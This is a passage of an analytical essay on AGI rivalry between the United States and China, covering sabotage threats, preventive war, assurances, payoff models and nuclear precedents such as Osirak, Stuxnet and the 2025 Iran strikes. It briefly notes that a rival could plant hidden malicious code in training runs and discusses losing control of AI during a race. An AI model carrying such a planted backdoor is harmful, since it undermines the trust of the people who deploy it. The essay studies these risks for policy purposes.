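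A missile shield would have to be nearly perfect too, and the rival could find ways through or around it. Fearon mentions decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably, underwater drones, and small bombs smuggled in like drugs. Greater intelligence might not help much against some of these methods. For example, no AI can work out the direction of an attack in advance if a general chooses it by tossing a coin in private.

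Fearon also expects delays between an AI-generated idea and a working military force. A brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. In Powell's model, a slower shift gives the rising state more time to compensate its rival, so these delays would make war less likely.

Fearon thinks AGI could still be dangerous. Better targeting could help a state seize territory that matters less to its opponent than national survival; his example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Even a modest improvement in one side's ability to strike first could start a new nuclear arms race, or make both sides quicker to fire in a crisis.

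He also dismisses as fanciful the idea that AI could persuade huge majorities to believe whatever its owner wanted. A ruling party that worries about losing control at home may be less sure. Nuclear weapons are a poor defense against a propaganda campaign, particularly if the government can't prove who is behind it.

Fearon makes a strong case that a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power is unlikely, but governments may not believe him. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders expect AGI to do, whether or not they are right.

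### How much reassurance is enough

In Patell and Guest's game, the rival holds back as long as

chance of being dominated ≤ cost of a preventive war / cost of being dominated

They derive this rule for a restrained leader that might turn aggressive, but the same arithmetic applies to other doubts. With the numbers above, the limit is 20/100, or 20%. If a preventive attack would probably lead to a nuclear war with a loss of 90, the limit rises to 90%. Nuclear weapons can therefore help by making domination less likely and by increasing the losses from a preventive attack.

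Rivals are also likely to be unsure whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would use one against them. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would then get it, and an 80% chance that it would then use it to trample China. The danger is 24%, and they attack. If American restraint lowers the last figure to 60%, the danger falls to 18%, and they wait, even though they still think the United States would probably trample them if it could. Patell and Guest conclude that partial reassurance can prevent a war even without proof. The reassurance may not have to last forever, since China might expect to catch up.

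China's actual estimate is hard to know. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, predicts that China will follow American AI development closely, but notes that influential people in China seem more skeptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. This skepticism lowers the danger for now, but a dramatic American breakthrough could quickly end it. Modest reassurance that had been enough might then fail, with little time to arrange anything stronger.

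*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines the decision from the attacker's side. Its final version, as quoted in the newsletter *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), gives four variables: the kind of power shift a state expects, how well a preventive attack would work, what it would cost, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. The rule above assumes that an attack always works. If an attack had only a 50% chance of stopping the American program, China would tolerate a 40% chance of being dominated rather than 20%.

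They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. According to the passages Clark quotes, the risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think the change will be fast and the first state's lead will last. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because convincing leaders that AI will be extremely powerful could make an attack more likely.

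Burdette and Demelash also found that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, and the final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats this finding. In Patell and Guest's game, by contrast, the danger is that the state that is behind attacks the leader. If the United States had AGI and China was close to building its own, American promises of restraint wouldn't remove the temptation for the United States to attack. China would have to convince Washington that it would be content with equality, and it would have as much trouble binding its future leaders as the United States would.

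## What does each type do when its program is threatened with sabotage?

A government that receives a sabotage threat can stop its AGI program, as the rival wants. It can also offer a bargain, hide the work, protect it, finish it sooner, or strike before the rival does.

In the IAPS paper, Oscar Delaney roughly estimates the chance that sabotage threats would work as their supporters expect if the United States were building superintelligence and China threatened it. Delaney sees a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, Delaney puts the chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months at 60%. If that happened, Delaney sees a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%. Delaney notes that a United States willing to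 risk war for dominance would be less likely to back down, but uses a single estimate for the chance of backing down, whatever the country's motives.

### How the same threat affects different states

Suppose a state thinks that if it continues its program, its rival has a 50% chance of carrying out a successful attack that does 30 in damage. Continuing therefore has an expected penalty of 15. Stopping has costs too. The state gives up whatever it hoped to gain by expanding, and it may fall under the power of a rival that has AGI, which would be a loss of 100. To keep things simple, assume that a state that continues avoids this second danger. It then stops if

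value of expansion + (chance of domination × 100) < expected penalty

| State | Cost of stopping | Cost of continuing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure greedy state | 12 | 15 | Stops |
| Security seeker | 10 | 15 | Stops |
| Security seeker, after the threat doubles its fear | 20 | 15 | Continues |
| Insecure greedy state | 12 + 10 = 22 | 15 | Continues |
| The same, with a larger penalty | 22 | 20 | Continues |
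| The same, with assurance | 12 + 5 = 17 | 15 | Continues |
| The same, with both | 17 | 20 | Stops |

The secure greedy state behaves as the deterrence model predicts. It wants AGI for gains worth 12, and the penalty it expects from sabotage is larger than that, so it gives up the program. But it does so only while it believes the threat. If it lowers its estimate of the chance of a successful attack from 50% to 35%, the expected penalty falls to 10.5 and it restarts the program.

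The security seeker sees a 10% chance that stopping would leave it at the rival's mercy, so its expected loss from stopping is 10, and it also gives in. This assumes that it learns nothing about the rival from the threat. In practice, it has just learned that the rival is willing to attack its territory to keep it from having AGI. If that raises its estimate of the chance of domination to 20%, its expected loss from stopping rises to 20 and it continues. The threat then stops only the greedy state, which wanted to conquer its neighbors.

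The insecure greedy state has two reasons to continue, greed and fear. It stops only if its rival both raises the penalty to 20 and offers *assurance*, a promise that it will be safe if it complies. Neither measure is enough alone, even if the promise halves its fear.

A bigger threat can sometimes stop a program despite the fear it creates. In the example, a penalty of 15 added 10 to the security seeker's cost of stopping, or two-thirds of a point of fear for each point of penalty. If that ratio held, a penalty above 30 would stop the security seeker, and one above 66 would stop the insecure greedy state. If each point of penalty added a full point of fear, no threat would stop either state. A government making a threat would need to know this ratio, which seems hard to measure beforehand.

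The three states would also want different bargains. The secure greedy state would accept a payment worth more than 12, though it might ask for another later. The security seeker would want its rival to stop as well. If both stopped and each could check on the other, its fear might disappear, and it would then lose nothing by stopping. The insecure greedy state would also stop under such an agreement, because it would still lose 12 by stopping, but that is less than the original penalty of 15. Asking for a mutual halt doesn't prove good motives, however, since a greedy state would also like its rival to stop, especially if it thought it could cheat.

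### Hiding, hardening, speeding up and striking first

A threatened state can also make sabotage less likely to succeed. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could harden its AI facilities, make its progress difficult for outsiders to judge, and commit itself to massive retaliation. They point out that the United States said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A rival that took this seriously might prefer living with the danger of American superintelligence to risking a nuclear war.

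Hiding appeals to every type if the burden of secrecy is small. Suppose secrecy cuts the chance of a successful attack from 50% to 20%, which lowers the expected damage to 6, and maintaining it adds a loss of 3. Continuing in secret then brings a total loss of 9, which is less than any state in the table would lose by stopping. They would all hide, and they could all announce that they had stopped.

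If secrecy cost 8 instead of 3, the total cost of hiding would be 14. The secure greedy state and the calm security seeker would now stop, while the insecure greedy state would hide. A security seeker whose fear had doubled would also hide, because it would lose 20 by stopping. Choosing to hide at this cost is therefore evidence that a state has strong reasons to continue, but those reasons could be greed, fear or both.

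Hardening AI systems against attack has similar appeal, and a state could want it without wanting to win a race. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States put avoiding strategic disaster first, whatever course AI takes, and they favor protecting the country's AI systems on defensive grounds. Their strategy doesn't aim to win the race or to slow it. But a Chinese analyst watching the construction might see only that American data centers were becoming harder to attack. Such protection takes years to build, so China could also be tempted to attack before it was finished.

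Speeding up shortens the time during which sabotage can work. If the 50% chance of a successful attack is spread evenly over two years, finishing in one year halves the penalty to 7.5. Skipping safety tests might save that year but add a 2% chance of an accident that would lose the state 100. The total expected loss would then be 9.5, still less than any type would lose by stopping. In that case, the threat would have increased the danger of losing control of AI, one of the two dangers that Hendrycks and his coauthors wanted sabotage to prevent.

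Striking first becomes attractive to a state when its alternatives look worse. If a state would lose 40 by launching a preventive attack, it attacks only when it would lose more than 40 by stopping its program and more than 40 by continuing. A secure greedy state that wants gains of 12 can always escape a threat by giving up those gains and stopping, so even an enormous penalty gives it no reason to attack. A security seeker has no such escape if the threat has convinced it that its rival means to dominate it. A harsh threat without assurance can therefore push a frightened state toward war, while a greedy one gives in. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, from a RAND newsletter, notes that great powers with fears like these have sometimes started preventive wars.

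*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes sessions of a RAND exercise in which participants advised a simulated American national security adviser during an AGI crisis. Players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would have an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Chinese officials who believed the same would presumably react in much the same way to an American program. Participants in an exercise don't bear the consequences of a war, so their choices are better evidence of which beliefs push people toward aggression than of how far a government would go.

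### Why a threat needs a promise

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that the threat "one more step and I shoot" deters someone only if it comes with an unspoken promise not to shoot if they stop. A person who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop.

This applies even to a secure greedy state, which doesn't fear domination but still needs to believe that obeying will spare it from sabotage. In the example, it stops because stopping costs 12 and the sabotage penalty is 15. If it expects to face a third of the penalty even after stopping, stopping costs 17 (12 + 5), so it continues. With the same expectation, the security seeker with a 10% fear is indifferent between stopping and continuing, because its cost of stopping rises to 15.

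*Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (2017), by Kydd and Roseanne McManus, studies the two together. For a threat to work, its target has to believe that refusing will bring harm and that giving in won't bring further demands. The second belief is especially hard to hold when the demand is to give up an AGI program, because the state would lose some of the power it would need to resist the next demand.

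Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro argued in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that the power that makes a state's threat believable can make its promise to hold back if the target complies less believable. A much stronger state can hurt its target badly, but it also loses little by breaking its word. Reid Pauly describes a related difficulty, the "assurance dilemma", in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024). The steps a government takes to prove that it will carry out a threat can suggest that it will do so even if the target complies.

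The best way for a state to make a threat to sabotage a data center believable might be to show that it has already broken into the computers there. But the target can't easily check that the attacker has left, so it may expect sabotage even if it complies. Delaney adds that China could plant hidden malicious code in American training runs, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then distrust its own models in military uses, and a deal could not easily restore that trust.

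A government weighing such a promise may remember Libya. Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up the country's nuclear program in December 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. North Korea's foreign ministry said that the bargain had been a way of disarming Libya before attacking it. The Western governments that intervened were reacting to an uprising that nobody had foreseen in 2003, so their promise may well have been sincere when they made it, but that does little to reassure a government deciding whether to accept a similar one.

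A state can't prevent sabotage by reassuring a rival that would attack regardless. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published in June 2026, describes this situation by modeling the United States and China as players in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Adding superweapons, repeated rounds or preemptive strikes to the model made the competition worse. These results depend on payoffs that, as in Glaser's account, don't fit two security seekers that still trust each other.

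Another table of payoffs shows how much a reciprocal offer can help. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use the following numbers to illustrate the view that states should race, a view they reject:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 4 | 2 |

Without a threat, the state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Suppose sabotage takes 1.5 from a state that races. If the rival holds back, racing is now worth 2.5, less than the 3 from holding back too, so the state would join a mutual halt. But if the rival keeps racing, the state still gets 0.5 from racing and 0 from holding back. To make the state stop, a rival that wants to keep its own program would need a penalty above 2, while one that is willing to stop needs only a little over 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of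 their numbers matters, so the exact thresholds mean little, but the comparison does show that offering to stop can replace part of a threat.

Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough about American AI projects to attack them, it would probably also be willing to limit its own AI in return for an American slowdown. If China attacked American programs while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. American politics could interfere even with a fair offer. Wildeford and Delaney expect opponents of a deal to call it weakness and surrender to blackmail, and Glaser argues that foreign threats tend to strengthen such hard-liners.

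Like Patell and Guest, Delaney doubts that a promise would still bind the United States once it had a decisive strategic advantage. But Delaney distinguishes this from an *overwhelming* strategic advantage, which would let the United States get its way with almost no loss to itself. With a merely decisive advantage, the United States could still lose a lot by crushing China. Doing so could divert resources from very fast economic growth, end profitable trade, and put American cities at risk if some Chinese nuclear weapons survived. These potential losses would give the United States a reason to keep a promise of restraint even when nobody could force it to.

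An August report from CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, shows how hard it is to threaten a rival and reassure it at the same time. The report calls for diplomatic channels with China on AI. It also urges the United States to keep American technology from helping Chinese AI, and to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. An American planner could reasonably want all three, but a Chinese official who read the report could reasonably suspect that the diplomacy was meant to buy time for the intervention.

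### Iraq after 1981

No state is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's AGI program to force it to stop, so the closest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programs. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had built for Iraq near Baghdad. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspectors had access to the site.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) found that Iraq had no organized nuclear weapons program before Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor. Some Iraqi leaders wanted the option of building a bomb, but the work had little direction. The raid convinced Saddam Hussein that Iraq was vulnerable and made him more committed to getting nuclear weapons. That September, he released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention, and Jafar went on to lead a secret effort to enrich uranium. Losing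 the reactor forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path, but a decade later, after much waste, it was close to being able to build a bomb.

Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said in a 2003 television interview that Iraq's nuclear program had grown from 400 scientists and technicians with $400 million to 7,000 people with $10 billion. His figures are probably best treated only as a sign of rapid growth, because other Iraqi scientists said he had exaggerated his own role, and his claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion turned out to be wrong.

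After the Israeli raid, Iraq hid its nuclear program and sped it up. Inspectors kept visiting Iraq's declared facilities through the 1980s while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in nearby buildings. Outsiders learned the size of the program only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. For ten years, a foreign government judging by what the inspectors saw might have concluded that the raid had stopped Iraq.

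Saddam was greedy by most definitions, having invaded Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990. He also had reason to be afraid, since he was fighting a war with Iran when Israel showed that it could bomb the outskirts of his capital. Iraq therefore looks like an insecure greedy state. Israel hadn't offered it safety in return for giving up its nuclear ambitions, and Iraq answered the raid with a secret program, as the example predicts such a state will when it faces a penalty without assurance. A frightened security seeker might have done the same, so we can infer Iraq's greed from its invasions but not from the program alone.

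The case also can't show that the raid made an Iraqi bomb more likely overall. Saddam might have started an organized program later even without the raid, and an intact reactor might have helped him. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence is strongest on the period immediately after the raid, when a weak interest in weapons became an organized effort to build them.

### Syria after 2007

On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near al-Kibar in eastern Syria. The United States later said the building was a nearly finished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria didn't retaliate. It denied that the building was a reactor, cleared the ruins and put up a new structure.

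Syria let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit the site once, in June 2008. They found particles of processed uranium, and Syria then refused their requests to return and to visit three other locations. In May 2011, the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. Nobody has publicly shown that Syria tried to build another one. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities gave inspectors wider access, and in 2025 the IAEA reported uranium particles at one of the three other locations.

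Syria apparently stopped, which is what both a secure greedy state and a calm security seeker would do in the example. But it may have been unable to continue, since it had depended on North Korea for the design and was in a civil war by 2011. Israel may also have made it easier for Assad to do nothing. It didn't officially admit to the attack until 2018, so he could deny that anything important had happened and avoid public humiliation.

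Syria's motives are hard to classify in any case. It wanted to recover the Golan Heights, which Israel captured in 1967. Syrians would call that restoring their own territory, while many Israelis would call it a threat to their security. Like the dispute over Taiwan, this one is partly about which country is trying to change the status quo.

### Iran from Stuxnet to the strikes of 2025

Iran has responded to threats and attacks in nearly every way a state can. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that it had halted its nuclear weapons program, the most alarming part of its work, in autumn 2003, mainly because of international pressure. It continued to enrich uranium, and in 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that it was also building a secret enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain that would help protect it from attack.

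In 2010, researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer program that made Iranian centrifuges spin at damaging speeds. Journalists and security experts have widely attributed it to the United States and Israel. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Stuxnet broke about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Iran replaced them, and it had about 19,000 centrifuges by the time it agreed to limit its nuclear program in 2015. Stuxnet delayed the program, but it wasn't coercion in Schelling's sense, because it was secret and came with no demand that Iran could have met to end the attack.

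Under the 2015 agreement, Iran cut its installed centrifuges to about 6,100, limited the purity and amount of its uranium, and accepted much closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored the sanctions. He argued that the limits would expire and that the agreement ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. Iran probably drew the simpler lesson that it could comply and still lose sanctions relief. It waited about a year before starting to exceed the limits.

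More sabotage followed, and Iran responded by speeding up its nuclear program. In November 2020, attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the leading figure in Iran's past weapons work. Within days, Iran's parliament passed a law calling for higher enrichment and less inspection. In April 2021, an explosion cut power to Natanz. That same week, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, far above the 3.67% that the agreement allowed and close to the roughly 90% used in weapons.

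On June 13, 2025, Israel began a large air campaign against Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and armed forces. American and Iranian negotiators had been due to meet in Oman two days later. On June 22, American bombers struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The Defense Department later estimated that the attacks had set the program back by up to two years. Iran had come under attack while it was still negotiating, which must have made any later promise harder to believe.

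The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% just before the attacks. By the agency's usual yardstick, that was enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. In early July, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and its inspectors left the country. A September agreement to restore inspections broke down after the United Nations brought back its sanctions and the IAEA's board demanded more information. By November 2025, the agency hadn't been able to verify the stockpile for five months. The bombing had destroyed equipment, but it had also left outsiders knowing much less about where the most dangerous material was.

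This record could mean that Iran wanted a bomb for regional dominance and took whatever route remained open, or that it wanted protection from two stronger enemies that had repeatedly attacked it. A mixed state would have done the same. Any government has a practical reason to keep inspectors out after a bombing, because the next attacker could use their findings to choose targets. Suppose that after an attack like the one in June 2025, 80% of greedy states and 70% of security seekers would keep inspectors out. An observer who began with even odds should then raise the probability of greed only from 0.50 to 0.53.

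Iran's actions before the attacks are somewhat better evidence. Uranium enriched to 60% had little civilian use, so Iran was at least trying to get closer to a weapon or gain bargaining leverage. But it could have wanted a weapon for either conquest or defense.

### How far the nuclear cases apply to AI

The three attacked states each responded differently, and money, foreign help and technical skill explain the differences at least as well as motives do. None of the three was clearly a pure security seeker. Governments tend to attack programs that belong to states they already distrust, so there are few examples of how a peaceful state would respond.

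AI would also change what sabotage can achieve. Israel could destroy Osirak in one raid because Iraq had only one such reactor. A country that lost a data center could move training elsewhere, and Wildeford and Delaney point out that spreading the work across many sites would leave fewer targets worth hitting. But Delaney argues that, for now, the computing power behind advanced AI is concentrated in few enough places that an attacker could do serious damage, and that defending it would take so much time and money that the attacker might catch up.

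Timing may be the most important difference. Iraq spent ten years on its secret program, which gave the world a chance to discover it. If AI takes over most AI research, a state that secretly continued might need only months. A commenter who defended the sabotage proposal in reply to Wildeford and Delaney thought rivals could still see and disrupt a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing automated research, and proposed making such a fleet a clear red line. A security seeker that didn't run such a fleet could then keep running ordinary AI services without fear of attack, but a greedy state would also know exactly what it had to hide.

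## What should a state do when it cannot tell which type it faces?

After studying everything it can about a rival's AGI program, a government may still find both greed and fear plausible motives. It can then err by threatening a security seeker and starting a spiral, or by failing to threaten a greedy state that a threat would have stopped.

### Weighing the two errors

Suppose that threatening a security seeker brings the government a loss of 30, because the rival becomes alarmed, hides its work and speeds it up. Not threatening a greedy state brings a loss of 70, because that state gets AGI and uses it to expand. The right choice brings no loss. If *p* is the probability that the rival is greedy, threatening has an expected loss of 30 × (1 − *p*), and not threatening has an expected loss of 70 × *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 0.3. Above that, the government should threaten, even if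 the rival is more likely to want only security.

A government usually has more than two options. It could combine defenses, a threat limited to a few dangerous activities, and assurance that the rival will be safe if it avoids those activities. Suppose this mixed policy results in a loss of 8 against a security seeker, which is still somewhat alarmed, and 15 against a greedy state, which still gets part of what it wants.

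| Probability of greed | Loss from doing nothing | Loss from threatening | Loss from the mixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.5 | 28.5 | 8.4 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 24 | 9.4 |
| 0.4 | 28 | 18 | 10.8 |
| 0.6 | 42 | 12 | 12.2 |
| 0.8 | 56 | 6 | 13.6 |

The mixed policy is best when the probability of greed is between about 0.13 and 0.59. In the earlier illustration, an observer who started at 0.5 and then studied the public record ended at 0.56 for the United States and 0.45 for China, both within that range.

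A good compromise also makes it less useful to learn the rival's motives. Suppose 40% of security seekers and 10% of greedy states would accept the offer of inspections. A government that thinks the two types equally likely, and can only threaten or do nothing, would threaten, at an average loss of 15. If it makes the offer first and drops the threat when the rival accepts, the average loss falls to 12.5. With the mixed policy available, the offer lowers the average loss only from 11.5 to 11.35, because the rival's reply hardly changes what the government should do.

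All of this depends on the losses. In general, threatening beats doing nothing when *p* is greater than

loss from threatening a security seeker / (that loss + loss from not threatening a greedy state)

If a greedy rival with AGI would end the government's independence, the second loss might be 1,000 instead of 70, and a 3% chance of greed would justify a threat. If threatening a frightened nuclear power could also end in disaster, so that both losses are 1,000, the chance of greed would have to exceed 50% to justify a threat. Two advisers who agree on how likely China is to be greedy can therefore give opposite advice because they estimate the losses differently.

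They may also disagree about whether threats work. If a threat stops a greedy state only half the time, the average loss against that state is still 35. The mixed policy is then better than threatening, however likely the rival is to be greedy, provided the mixed policy's own loss doesn't rise much. Even against a rival that is certainly greedy, the threat would have to work at least 79% of the time to beat a mixed policy with a loss of 15.

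### The case for threatening either type

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the sabotage proposal that Hendrycks and colleagues published that March. They argue that no state can trust a rival with a monopoly on superintelligence. An American promise to use superintelligence peacefully, for example, would not reassure Russia. On this view, the loss from failing to stop a greedy state is so large that the probability of that loss hardly matters.

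They also think critics exaggerate how much threats add to the danger. Intelligence agencies and cyber forces will spy on rival AI projects and prepare attacks on them anyway, so poor information and premature strikes are risks of any race to superintelligence. Suppose a state would still lose 20 by doing nothing against a security seeker, because of unannounced sabotage and panic. Threatening the rival would then add only 10 to that loss, and the threshold would fall from 0.3 to about 0.13. This is a good argument for agreeing on limits and on the order of escalation, but a weaker one for making threats that a state wouldn't otherwise have made, since the mixed policy would also reduce the confusion.

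Hendrycks and Khoja would aim the most serious threats at one activity, AI systems doing AI research with no people involved, which they call an "intelligence recursion." Even allies would have reason to object, since they too would suffer if the developer lost control. Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that a recursion could succeed in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections it would take months to years.

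They don't expect threats to stop every program. A determined state might still choose a slower and safer method, or move money from research to protection. They also don't think the limits have to be exact. They point out that American hints of a nuclear response to cyberattacks are vague, yet no rival had taken down the American power grid. That is weak evidence that vague threats work, since rivals may have had other reasons not to try.

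Hendrycks and Khoja also write that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. If Washington threatened China over automated research while American companies pursued it, a frightened Chinese government could reasonably conclude that the United States wanted a monopoly. The threat therefore fits the mixed policy only if the United States accepts the same limits on automated research that it demands of China.

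They are less convincing on the rival's reaction. If a state hardens its program and refuses transparency and negotiation despite repeated warnings, they would take this as "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions." But a security seeker also has reason to protect a program that someone has threatened to attack. Suppose 90% of greedy states and 75% of security seekers would harden theirs. Hardening should then raise the probability that the rival is greedy only from 0.50 to 0.55. Refusing to negotiate is better evidence of greed, though a frightened state might refuse too. A government that followed this advice could frighten a security seeker into hardening its program and then treat the hardening as a reason to escalate, as in the spiral model.

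### Would sabotage threats be believable?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage can deter as nuclear weapons do. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can usually see it coming and knows who launched it. AI progress comes in small steps, and no single step may seem worth a war. Most people also regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data center as outrageous, so the attacker would look like the aggressor. In 2025 they estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal American models. If the gap stays that small, neither side has much reason to attack.

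They sketch an American alternative that combines secrecy, hardened facilities and threats of massive retaliation, and would preserve a chance of "decisive US victory." They call it risky and don't commit to it. It might work well against a greedy China that feels secure, but it could be disastrous against a frightened China, because the United States would be hiding its intentions while keeping open the possibility of dominance.

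Michael Mazarr of RAND makes a different objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He adds that there is no obvious moment to attack, that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could block the strike, and that each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia.

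Hendrycks and Khoja think an attacker has easier options. The largest data centers give off too much heat to bury easily, most AI companies have poor security, and the supply chain for advanced chips is so fragile that an attacker could block it for months or years. They and Mazarr may both be right, since delaying a program for months is much easier than ending it. A delay helps if the attacker can use the time to catch up or negotiate, but if the rival just rebuilds, the attacker has gained little and revealed its hostility.

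Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" instead. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would also gather better intelligence on AI, avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its whole society to withstand AI-related attacks and accidents. Mazarr emphasizes this preparation most, and compares it to the Cold War nuclear forces that could survive a first strike.

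This proposal doesn't require China to be a security seeker. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, at different times in different fields, so that no state could seize everything at once. A greedy state would then gain much less from being slightly ahead, and the loss in the example might be closer to 20 than 70. A loss of 20 would raise the threshold for threatening from 0.3 to 0.6. If a sudden breakthrough did give one state a huge lead, Mazarr's policy would offer few ways to stop that state. Mazarr also accepts that leaders might act because they believed such a breakthrough was coming, even if it wasn't.

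### Protection, retaliation and reassurance

Karl Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues describes three ways a state can discourage a preventive attack on its program: making the attack likely to fail, threatening to retaliate, and giving the rival reasons to prefer peace.

Protection works without anyone having to believe a threat or a promise. But most of the cost comes at the start, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. It may try even with a small chance of success if, as with some cyberattacks, an attempt costs almost nothing.

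Retaliation can be cheaper because the United States and China already have powerful armed forces. A large missile strike on American data centers would be impossible to hide and very dangerous for the attacker. Covert sabotage is harder to deter because the attacker may expect to escape blame, and few people would believe a threat to answer it with nuclear weapons.

Reassurance reduces the rival's reason to attack. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the rival behaves well. He also points out that China may not want to sabotage American AI. If China plans to let American companies make the discoveries and then put them to better use, an attack would destroy what it hopes to copy.

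These approaches can undermine one another. A state can't fully protect its data centers and also reassure its rival by leaving them vulnerable. Sharing technology may ease suspicion but strengthen the rival, and forces built for retaliation could also attack first. A government that wants to combine all three approaches needs measures that don't conflict. Mueller's candidates include systems that recover quickly from damage, better ways of tracing attacks, and forms of reassurance that don't require vulnerability.

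Frelinger and Mueller build their "AGI Rideout" strategy mainly around protection. They draw on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, and add a program to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals develop them. They aim to leave American leaders with as many choices as possible in a world with advanced AI. The strategy doesn't require an estimate of China's motives, because it would reduce what a greedy China could gain from an attack without demanding that a frightened China stop its own program. But it wouldn't prevent China from losing control of a dangerous AI, and some countermeasures might look like preparation for war.

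This strategy also conflicts seriously with the one Hendrycks and Khoja recommend. Frelinger and Mueller see hardening as a way to keep the peace, but Hendrycks and Khoja warn that some hardening could look like a drastic escalation. If the United States followed Frelinger and Mueller's strategy and China followed Hendrycks and Khoja's, American defenses could provoke the attack they were meant to survive. The two governments would need to agree beforehand on what protection each could build.

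### When an agreement not to race is worth the risk

Katzke and Futerman favor a verified agreement not to build superintelligence. They assume that states mainly want to survive, so their argument is about security seekers, and they show that even these states might race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one with an equally bad result. The United States will then build its own, even though it would much prefer that nobody built one.

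In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative game, a state gets a payoff of 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. The state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still allow cooperation.

This result depends heavily on the small gap between the payoff when both states race (1) and the payoff for holding back alone (0). The argument assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, so holding back alone should be far worse than 0. If it were worth −100, with the other payoffs unchanged, a state would need 93% confidence that its rival would also hold back. Defenders of the argument could reply that racing is also far more dangerous than the game suggests, because it could lead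 to war or loss of control. If both sides racing were worth −90, the required confidence would fall to about 56%. That is much easier to reach than 93%, but it still requires far better inspections than the original threshold of one in nine would.

They are more hopeful about inspections than Vaynman and Volpe, though they accept that a treaty covering all AI would probably fail. They argue that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centers that outsiders could distinguish from most civilian ones. States could also keep these data centers separate from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors would see fewer secrets. They acknowledge that inspections would get harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

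A greedy state might refuse to hold back even if it trusted its rival. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, gives a formula that helps show why. If a rival has paused, building superintelligence alone is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below

value of winning / (value of winning + harm from disaster)

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a state should prefer a mutual pause once the risk of disaster passes 10%. The post applies the same values to both sides. But if a greedy state values winning four times as much as a security seeker does, because it also wants to conquer its neighbors, its threshold is 4/13, or about 31%. At a risk of 20%, a security seeker would keep an agreement to pause, and a greedy state would break it if it could. One commenter added that an individual leader might want superintelligence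 quickly in the hope of escaping death from old age, so a leader's private ambitions could matter as well as the country's.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a condition for when each country will speed up whatever the other does:

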